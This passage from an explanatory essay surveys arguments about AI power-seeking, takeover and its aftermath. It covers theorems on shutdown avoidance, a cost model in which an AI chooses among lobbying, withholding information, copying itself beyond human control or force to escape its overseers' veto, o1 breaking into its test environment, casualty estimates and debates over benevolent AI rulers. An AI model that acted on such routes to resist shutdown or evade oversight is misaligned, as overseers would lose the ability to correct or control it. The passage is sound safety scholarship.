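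Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual AI by counting states. Suppose engineers replaced the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI could move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most sets of rewards favour going there, which would give engineers an easy way to make AI safe. A clever AI might see that all the sheep are much the same, but if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the AI will do, and counting them no longer shows that it would resist shutdown.

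A similar counting argument would make ordinary decency look like a fluke. There are many ways to harm an old lady waiting to cross the road and only a few ways to help her, so most rearrangements of a person's values would favour harming her. Thorstad denies that decent people are just lucky, because upbringing doesn't shape values at random. AI training doesn't shape them at random either.

Clark reports two later results that answer part of this objection. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem from ideal planners to a much broader class of decision-makers. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their argument still concerns a set of possible goals, and developers need to know which one their training will produce.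 Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not aim at reward in the way the theorems might suggest.

### Would an AI pursue power just because it is useful?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Clark reports that Gallow found such an agent leans towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but is no more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. Thorstad adds Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

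Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He measures power by the range of gambles an agent can choose from, where a gamble gives each possible outcome some probability. If one option offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to take it and may even accept some risk or loss to get it.

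Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such choice and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving the others at a twelfth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option and rule out the bad outcome, because it is then certain to succeed, while the second option would give it eleven chances in twelve. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should take the second option, which gives it one chance in four instead of one in nine.

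This problem matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. If it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, it could get nearly everything it wanted, whatever its goals. Tarsney thinks most agents would find such power tempting, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. In a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may predict rather little.

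Tarsney also doesn't settle when gaining the power to do things, in Bales's sense, means taking power from other people. For example, if friends would each accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, they all have absolute power over the pizza, but only until they disagree and refuse to give way.

Thorstad thinks the debate moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, even if power would help with most goals, most intelligent agents might not pursue it. They could also pursue it in moderation, as people pursue a salary, without permanently disempowering everyone else. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would go to that extreme, and Thorstad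 finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

The usual argument is that AI systems will be misaligned. Misalignment comes in degrees, however, and an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals and that this would be lethally dangerous. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that even training that selects for helpful and honest behaviour could leave an AI with strange goals that would lead to danger in new surroundings.

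Thorstad replies that many of the known examples come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The chatbot's answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an AI hiding its aims would give the same answer. Carlsmith had already pointed out that a capable AI will probably understand what people want whether or not it shares those goals.

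Thorstad's argument is about permanent, catastrophic disempowerment, but a restriction can fall well short of that. A person who would never rob a bank might still vote to close a dangerous laboratory. Similarly, an AI with mostly decent values could refuse to kill or rule anyone but still prevent people from building a rival AI.

### What could an AI do about the human veto?

Clark accepts part of Gallow's criticism but builds an argument that doesn't depend on the AI's goals being random. Suppose a project takes ten years and people can shut the AI down in the first year. The project, whatever its aim, is less likely to succeed if they do. Clark concedes that this shows the AI has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but not how strong that incentive is. The AI might also respond without force, by complying, making itself indispensable so that people hesitate to switch it off, or influencing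 the people in charge.

Clark compares the alternatives by what each would gain the AI over compliance. In simplified notation:

gain = a × r − c − b × h

Here a is the chance that a method works, r is the share of the expected loss it would recover, and c is the value the AI gives up to use it. b is the chance that the method provokes people into intervening, in which case the AI would lose a further h. In the starting example, the AI loses 10 by leaving people free. Suppose a quiet lobbying campaign takes 0.5 of value to run and has a 60 per cent chance of recovering half of that loss. It also has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a shutdown, in which the AI would lose the 90 it could otherwise expect. The AI's net gain is 3 − 0.5 − 1.8, or 0.7. Forcible restriction with a 10 per cent risk of failure would leave the AI 1.8 worse off than compliance, so lobbying is the better choice even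 though it often fails.

Clark notes that employees and companies are in a similar position. They rarely overthrow the people who can dismiss or regulate them, but they lobby, withhold information and become too big to fail.

An AI that still needs people for electricity, chips and repairs might lose more by getting rid of them than by tolerating their interference. This dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom, because they could still run the power stations after the AI had barred them from AI research. The AI would also lose very little by shutting out only the few people who control its off switch. Clark adds that it could copy itself to computers outside human control, escaping people's veto without harming anyone.

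Clark's argument applies only to an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in human correction. It does not apply to an AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, or to Russell's proposed machines, which would take a person's attempt to switch them off as a sign that their plan was bad.

Clark conjectures that settled goals are the norm, because current training methods do not build in uncertainty about the goal. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI that accepts correction may tend to become more correctable over time. Clark acknowledges that no existing result shows which view is right.

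### How much rests on an easy takeover?

Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would do for them.
2. Developers will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
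4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent.

Most people never try to rule anyone, though they too can plan and understand power. Carlsmith argues that this is because people have roughly equal abilities, live under laws and have moral scruples, so seeking great power isn't worth it for most of them. Few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque.

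He allows that an AI might fail to notice that gaining power would help it achieve its aims. In one of his examples, a system that runs an electrical grid wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns during storms. The system is misaligned and harmful, but it doesn't threaten human control if it never considers plans such as hacking into more computers. Training might produce AI systems that never consider such plans, though he suspects it would be difficult to make a planner that understands the uses of power and reliably overlooks them.

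In later work he sets out the motives and options an AI would need to have before it would try to take over. It must care about the results of its actions, and its goals must extend far enough into the future for it to gain control and then use it. An AI whose goal is to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. The AI must also prefer takeover to its best peaceful option. That depends on its chance of success, how much more it would gain, how bad failure would be, and how strongly it objects to methods such as lying or killing.

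He considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, because a company that wants a profit this year doesn't need an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. But he thinks those arguments depend most heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If it could, even a tiny benefit would be enough to motivate it. Bostrom once imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. The story makes sense only if the AI could take over with almost no effort or risk.

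The AI's other motives matter much more when its odds of success are lower. At a 20 per cent risk of failure, the AI in the starting example would expect a value of about 78 from restricting people and 90 from leaving them free. Developers might be able to train an AI to avoid hacking and lying if those were its only routes to power, but an AI with a thousand other routes could probably find one that the training did not cover. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems too weak to take over easily can help with computer security and alignment research, which would make takeover harder for the stronger systems that follow.

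## Would an AI in control kill people, confine them or leave them alone?

If AI systems seized control, their reasons for doing so would not settle what happened to the eight billion people in their power. Extinction gets most of the attention. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Such an estimate combines the chance that AI takes over with the chance that a takeover kills everyone, and people who agree about the first can disagree widely about the second.

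### How people might die

Industrial growth could kill everyone without any AI setting out to do so, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 18 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an AI ran its factories on nuclear reactors and doubled its energy use every year, starting from the present human total, the extra heat would equal 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight in under seven years and warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C. In under seven more years, the extra heat would equal all of the absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature would be about 50°C higher than now.

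The AI could avoid overheating Earth by moving its industry into space and surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. But then the plants on Earth would get no light. Earth catches only a tiny share of the Sun's output, which depends on its radius R and its distance from the Sun d:

share = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would lose little by sparing the small share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky replies, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), that the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. The AI would likewise need a reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth.

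Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He argues partly from commercial incentives. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the target and read off the answer. But this shows only persistence at an assigned task, since a model that works hard until it has the answer and then stops would have done the same.

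An AI would gain relatively little energy from burning living things. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that square metre. The AI could gain that energy only once. An AI that cared nothing for life might still take it, since it could harvest the Sun's energy as well.

People could also die in the struggle for control. A weak AI might be unable to win without killing most of them, and even after winning it might kill the survivors to stop them from building a rival. Christiano, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought that a war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no competitors gains very little in the long run by growing a few days faster, but in a war those few days could decide who wins. Either side could then lose by slowing down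 to spare people, even if both wanted to spare them.

### What would it cost to spare people?

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, because crops waste most of the light they receive, but still only a small fraction of that sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares use the 800-gigawatt figure in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect the AI to withhold even this much power unless it cares enough about people's survival or the consequences of their survival.

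For an AI in a hurry, the bigger drawback of keeping people alive is delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth habitable would cause a longer delay, since much of the growth would have to happen in space. He thinks that delay would probably be under a year and almost certainly under three.

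Delay matters to a patient AI mainly because the universe is expanding, so some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach while it waits. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, might take only a trillionth of that total. A very slight wish to keep humans alive might therefore be enough for the AI to shelter or upload them while the oceans boiled.

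Christiano argues that humans spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things they care little about. For humanity as a whole, a trillionth is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on preserving the environment, and would probably do so to treat fictional characters well or show respect to gods they don't believe in. An AI trained on human writing, by people who tried to make it kind, might easily end up with a similarly weak concern for humans.

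An AI might also keep people alive in order to trade. People would have little to offer the AI itself, but an alien civilisation might value them, and an AI that expected to meet one could keep humans to trade. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two agents that can never communicate might each do something the other wants, because each can predict that the other is reasoning in the same way. He tentatively estimates that trade of one kind or another accounts for about 60 per cent of the hope that weak motives would lead an AI to spare people, and that the AI's own concern for them accounts for the rest.

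This relies heavily on buyers whom nobody has observed. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* added that even if such buyers exist, some might pay more for a pristine frozen copy of humanity than for a living one that had changed over millions of years, and a digital copy could be sold to more of them. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored minds to aliens, but expects most versions of this plan to include a step that most people would call death.

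### Is slight caring enough?

The argument that an AI would spare people because it would take few resources assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. Another commenter objected that people don't usually divide their spending in proportion to how much they value each thing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples.

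The share is also tiny only relative to the whole. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about life after humanity loses control, puts the number of galaxies still within reach at about 4 billion. A billionth of that is about four galaxies, which contain hundreds of billions of stars.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each killing as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing everyone would be as bad for the AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would give up the solar system to keep people alive. But a galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars. If sparing people caused a delay that put even one such galaxy out of reach, this AI would let them die.

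Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people, however much that turned out to be. People often seem to have values like this. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who mostly judge actions by their total results, would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. They respect those who already exist and don't treat them as poorly arranged matter.

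Both sides reason correctly from their own assumptions, so they disagree about what sort of values training produces. An AI that ranks whole universes by how much of something they contain has no reason to make an exception for Earth. An AI that has learned something like manners might make one without calculating whether it was worthwhile. Such manners seem more plausible in models trained on human writing than in an AI with one simple goal, although nobody knows whether they would survive as the AI grew more capable and revised its own thinking.

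Even if an AI does act on its slight preferences, some of them could be fatal to humans. It might slightly prefer Earth to be more beautiful, more law-abiding or better for wildlife, and each could be easier to achieve without people. Soares similarly expects weak concern for humans to become distorted, so that the AI makes something it likes better than existing people.

### How many would die?

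Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He estimates about a 20 per cent chance that this motive would not be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, be racing a rival, or never get round to such a minor project. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. He then allows for AI systems that care much more than slightly, and for some that do not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

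He adds an 8 per cent chance of mass death, half of it extinction, because an AI actively wants people dead or changed beyond recognition. If growth has not already caused extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Altogether he arrives at a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is:

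0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

These figures assume that misaligned AI has taken over. If Greenblatt is right, and if AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, Hubinger's odds would imply at least a 40 per cent chance of takeover within ten years.

Greenblatt has revised his own estimates considerably. Under Soares's post he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI in control would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later cut it to 20 per cent. After the debate about his notes, he raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to 35 per cent and the chance that it causes extinction to 25 per cent. If the rest of his calculation stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. Christiano guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Such numbers are useful mainly for showing which assumptions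 matter, and Greenblatt doubts that moderate changes in them should alter what anyone does.

The writer John Clark Levin doubts that an AI would kill about half of humanity. He draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle are deadly to only half the passengers. He also expects that people would fight back if they saw the oceans beginning to boil. Either they would win early, or the AI would destroy the armies, hospitals and power grids that protect everyone, leaving the survivors almost defenceless. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it leaves nobody alive or only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. Most of the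 cases in which fewer than 1 per cent die involve no AI takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

Levin's comparison works best if people resist together and lose together, as passengers in one cabin would. But people live on every continent, and a disaster that empties one country may spare another. Killing everyone would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species, according to an analysis in Scientific American. The analysis found that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would need either to hunt down the survivors or to make the planet uninhabitable.

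### Could an AI make people harmless without killing them?

Even if killing people would be easier than monitoring them, as Soares thinks, an AI might not choose to do it. Humans rarely exterminate what threatens them. They vaccinate against diseases, fence off dangerous animals and sign treaties with hostile states. An AI could likewise limit only the abilities that threatened it, and let people go on farming, trading and writing novels.

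Humans sometimes choose extermination when it takes little effort. For example, they wiped out smallpox in the wild and kept samples in two laboratories. An AI that scanned everyone's brain and never ran the copies would treat humanity much the same way. Greenblatt counts uploads that nobody runs as deaths.

Containment would also have to last for millions of years, and in that time someone might work out in their head how to build a rival AI and find a hidden place to run it. But by then the rival would have only the computing power that people could collect on Earth, while the AI in control would have the output of a star or more. An AI that far ahead might not need to ban computers. The restrictions would therefore probably be most severe soon after a takeover, when people could still do serious damage.

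### A good life with a permanent ceiling

If an AI stopped fearing people and slightly preferred that they live, they might live very well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of the current course of AI development. It compares the AI's attitude to how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably would not want to destroy if they could spare it safely and with little effort. A mature superintelligence would also have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to treat people like factory-farmed animals, which suffer because someone profits from them. Excellent medicine, peace and protection from accidents would use only a fraction of whatever resources the AI had set aside for humanity.

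This arrangement would still limit how far human minds could grow. Brains and computers both need matter and energy to think. If the AI left people all the sunlight that falls on Earth, they could increase their energy use more than 9,000 times and enlarge their minds with machines, but a mind that ran on the rest of the Sun's output would still have about two billion times as much power. No law would forbid a human from becoming its equal, but nobody on Earth could ever collect enough energy to do it.

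Intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to power, and a small mind can sometimes solve a large problem by taking longer. People under this ceiling might go on making discoveries for millions of years. But some ideas may require more memory than people could build, and they would always be too late on questions where speed mattered. According to the essay, a small allotment would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last in the very distant future, as stars burn out and energy runs short.

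The AI could raise the limit on human intelligence while giving up very little. Greenblatt estimates that a patient AI would lose far less by giving people a whole star after a few decades than by the first month's delay. People would then have about two billion times as much energy as on Earth alone, but only one star out of roughly 400 billion billion, so the most capable minds would still be far beyond them. People today have no other galaxies, so their loss would be the chance that their descendants might one day have them, and with them the chance to become as capable as any mind there is.

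One commenter thought an AI was unlikely to leave people alive but powerless, because it would let them die if it valued them a little less and share power with them if it valued them a little more. But the range in between looks wider than that. An AI that devoted a millionth of its resources to people would be a thousand times more generous than one that devoted a billionth, and both would leave people alive and powerless. A more serious worry is that an AI this ungenerous could preserve humanity without preserving anyone now alive. In reply to another comment, the essay's author accepts that an AI might let everyone die and later recreate the species from genetic records and internet archives.

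### The ruler with a stake in its subjects

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that an AI could have reason to restrain itself even if it had no kindness. Thompson imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they stay. The case most relevant to this section is a single AI that nobody can punish or escape.

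This AI can seize all the zinc at once and gain S, but people will then see little point in mining more, so it will gain only a small amount s in each later period. Alternatively it can tax them, gaining a moderate amount T every period for as long as it rules. How it compares the two depends on δ, the value it puts on a gain in the next period as a fraction of the same gain now. Taxing pays when:

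δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose seizure brings the AI 100 in the first period and 5 in each later one, while the tax brings 30 every period. The AI prefers to tax if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He thinks it would rule as a "rational autocrat" and might commit itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, since an impatient ruler plunders. Carlsmith's point about time horizons favours such training, because a short-sighted AI has less reason to seize power in the first place. This is compatible with Thompson's warning, which is about how an AI would rule after a takeover.

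The model works only if people's output remains worth having. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. A country that is better at making everything can still gain from trade by concentrating on what it does best, and the weaker country gains too. In Yudkowsky's example, a country can spend eight hours baking buns and swap them for hot dogs that would have taken it nine hours to make. Similarly, an AI might leave the mining to people and save its own attention for harder work.

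Yudkowsky replies that the principle takes the workers' existence for granted. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay, and many went to the slaughterhouse. People need land, energy and food, and an AI might get more from those resources by using them for machines. Thompson's model gives the AI no such choice. Suppose it could clear people away at a single cost of 200 and then earn 60 per period from machines in their place. Its total gains, with later ones discounted, would be:

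| Value of the next period (δ) | Tax people | Seize everything | Replace people with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | −80 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 400 |

The impatient AI plunders and the moderately patient one taxes, as Thompson predicts. But the most patient one replaces people, because it can wait longest for the gains to make up for the initial loss. With these numbers, people are safe only if δ is between about 0.74 and 0.85. An AI's patience protects people only while it has no better use for the resources they live on, and a superintelligence would presumably keep looking for one.

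In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and the AI would then have to pay in advance for anything more. This assumes that people are free to stop working, but an AI strong enough to take everything they own could probably also threaten them until they worked. If an AI needs nothing from people but harms them with pollution, Thompson suggests they could pay it to stop, though he does not explain what they would have that it wanted.

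Thompson accepts that the AI ruler he imagines might be a slave-owner, and says that a patient one would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. That condition could curtail human intelligence. Several American states once made it a crime to teach slaves to read, because literate slaves might organise or escape. An AI that wanted zinc would train good miners and engineers, but it would have no reason to teach them how to build another AI.

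People might lose their livelihoods even if no AI planned to get rid of them. A post on the AI Impacts blog treats mass unemployment and extinction from AI as basically the same problem, because in both cases more capable agents with other goals make it harder for people to get resources and use them for their own ends. AI systems might gradually outbid people for land and electricity until human wages no longer covered the cost of staying alive.

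## Could a kind or obedient AI still hold people back?

An AI could restrict people without wanting anything for itself. Jack Williamson built his story "With Folded Hands" (1947) on that idea. Robots called humanoids open a shop in the town where a man named Underhill sells cruder machines. They have one rule, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they follow it exactly. As Stoddard recounts in *Perfect Servants* (2006), they won't let Underhill's wife cook, because of the knives and the hot stove. They stop people from driving, since human drivers have accidents, and from reading novels, since the characters are unhappy and in danger. When people find this unbearable, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the urge to rebel. By the end, Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

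Stoddard compares the humanoids' rule with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm, and it must obey people except where that would break the first law. In both cases protection outranks obedience, so the machines would disobey an order to stop protecting someone. Asimov thought such machines would make life better, but his machines also work against people who want to decide for themselves. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines that plan the world economy start making slight errors that always hurt businessmen who oppose machine planning. These men lose money and influence, although nobody forbids them to do anything.

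In ordinary life, people seldom have to choose between safety, happiness, freedom and growth. The humanoids put safety first. They also produce happiness of a sort. After their inventor tries to destroy them, he has brain surgery, loses all memory of his past and announces that he is happy. But people lose their freedom and any chance to develop, because the humanoids forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", as Kirkus Reviews puts it. More freedom doesn't always bring more growth, either. A child learns more when her parents make her go to school, though she has less freedom. An adult who is allowed many hobbies but no experiments may feel free and never discover anything.

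How much an AI would forbid depends on whether it weighs these values or ranks them. Suppose a woman wants to spend a day climbing a mountain, with a one in 10,000 chance of dying. If an AI values her life at a million points, the danger is an expected loss of 100 points. An AI that weighs values would let her go if it thought the pleasure, the free choice and the skill she gained were worth more than that. An AI that ranks safety above everything else would stop her even if the chance of death were one in ten billion. The AI that weighs values would restrict people much less, but it would still set the weights. If it valued the day at 50 points, it would stop her even if she valued it at 500.

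### A nanny for two hundred years

Some people would accept a guardian if the alternative looked worse. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), argued with some reluctance for building one. His AI Nanny would be about as far above people as people are above apes. It would watch the world through online and offline surveillance, and control a huge force of robots as well as factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would also stop anyone from developing technologies that might prevent it from doing its job.

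Goertzel wanted the nanny to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He thought nobody could in practice halt technical progress, and that each advance lets smaller groups do more damage with less money and skill. He asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they teamed up with terrorists, and how much more they could do in twenty years. He thought governments were too slow to keep watch. He wrote that he hated bosses, but he considered the nanny, like government, an offensive thing that human nature makes necessary.

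Unlike the humanoids, the nanny would have limits. Its programming would strongly discourage it from rewriting its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested it had misread its instructions. It would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity for ever, an outcome he had called undesirable in the essay.

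Nobody knows how to build even the temporary version safely. According to the online forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a nanny would be harder to build than a friendly superintelligence. In his view, the main difficulty is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself to become far more intelligent, and a nanny would never rewrite itself in this way.

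He is probably right that the nanny avoids this difficulty, but its programmers would still have to get the goals right. They would have to define harm, dangerous technology and what most people would oppose if they knew more, and the nanny would enforce its reading of those definitions with an army of robots. Goertzel conceded that there is no perfect way to specify such goals, and that the nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to be open-minded. People might also struggle to use the 200 years, because learning how to build a safe superintelligence would probably require experiments with powerful AI, which a nanny might well forbid.

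Goertzel also had to explain why the nanny would ever give up power. He answered that Omohundro's arguments about AI drives apply mainly to systems competing with rivals of similar strength, which the nanny would not have. But Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist shutdown even without rivals. A nanny that expected to protect people better than its successor would have a similar reason to keep power past its deadline, unless it valued meeting the deadline at least as much as protecting people.

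### Could people be free under a kind ruler?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people should not want a friendly superintelligence even if it works perfectly. Minsky's remark about computers keeping people as pets has found at least one enthusiast in Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet". For Sparrow, a pet with a kind owner still has an owner. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in premises, which in condensed form run as follows:

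1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes his account of domination from Pettit, who calls interference "arbitrary" when the person subject to it has no control over it, however sensible or well meant it may be. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. A tax collector interferes far more than this rider does, but need not dominate anyone in a working democracy, because voters can change the tax law.

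Sparrow thinks the usual defences of friendly AI fail this test. An AI that interfered only for people's own good would be a benevolent dictator. An AI that asked people what they wanted and carried it out, as Russell hopes, would come closer to passing. But citizens control a government because they can ultimately overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye as equals. People who survived only as long as a superintelligence let them would have good reason to flatter it.

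Sparrow sees only one way to preserve freedom, an AI that could not act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build it, and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would count as an intelligent agent. Luck finds the second doubt weak, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. If such an AI cannot be built, however, friendliness alone cannot make people free, and Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider AI research altogether.

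### Does God dominate people?

Luck tests the argument by applying it to God. The philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, with a perfect goodness that follows from his knowledge and freedom. Such a being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could prevent it, so if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who wants God to exist, including nonbelievers. To avoid that conclusion, they need to find either a relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence or a fault in the argument.

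Luck considers four ways God might differ from a superintelligent AI and finds no relevant difference. God's goodness doesn't set him apart, because by Sparrow's reasoning a benevolent dictator still dominates. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove him if he ignored them. If an AI's fixed desires meant it wasn't an agent, then a God who cannot want anything immoral wouldn't be one either. And people can hardly look God in the eye as equals. Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the free state he recommends, which suggests to Luck that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's.

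Luck therefore rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free, and describes two futures to show why. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people technologies that slowly corrupt them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life in the first future, where the AI can't act against human interests, but the AI in the second can, and stops them. Luck prefers the second future, and proposes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while someone can still step in when that is right. Parents already have such power over their children. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy, which matter more than the freedom they would gain.

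The story about the aliens doesn't support all of Luck's argument, because the people in it are about to kill others. Most people agree that force may be used to stop a killer, but that doesn't justify stopping a climber who endangers only herself. Parents do stop children from endangering themselves, but Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. A parent's power also normally ends when the child grows up, whereas a superintelligence might never regard people as grown up.

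Luck's four tests don't cover another difference between God and AI. Swinburne's God is necessarily good, but engineers have to make an AI good and may fail without noticing. Building a superintelligence is therefore dangerous in a way that hoping for a perfect being is not, because it gives power to whatever the training produces. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

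Much then depends on why freedom from domination matters. If it matters because rulers tend to abuse their power, good enough evidence of an AI's kindness would make up for losing that freedom. Such evidence would be irrelevant if people have a reason to want no master at all.

### When the gap itself is the problem

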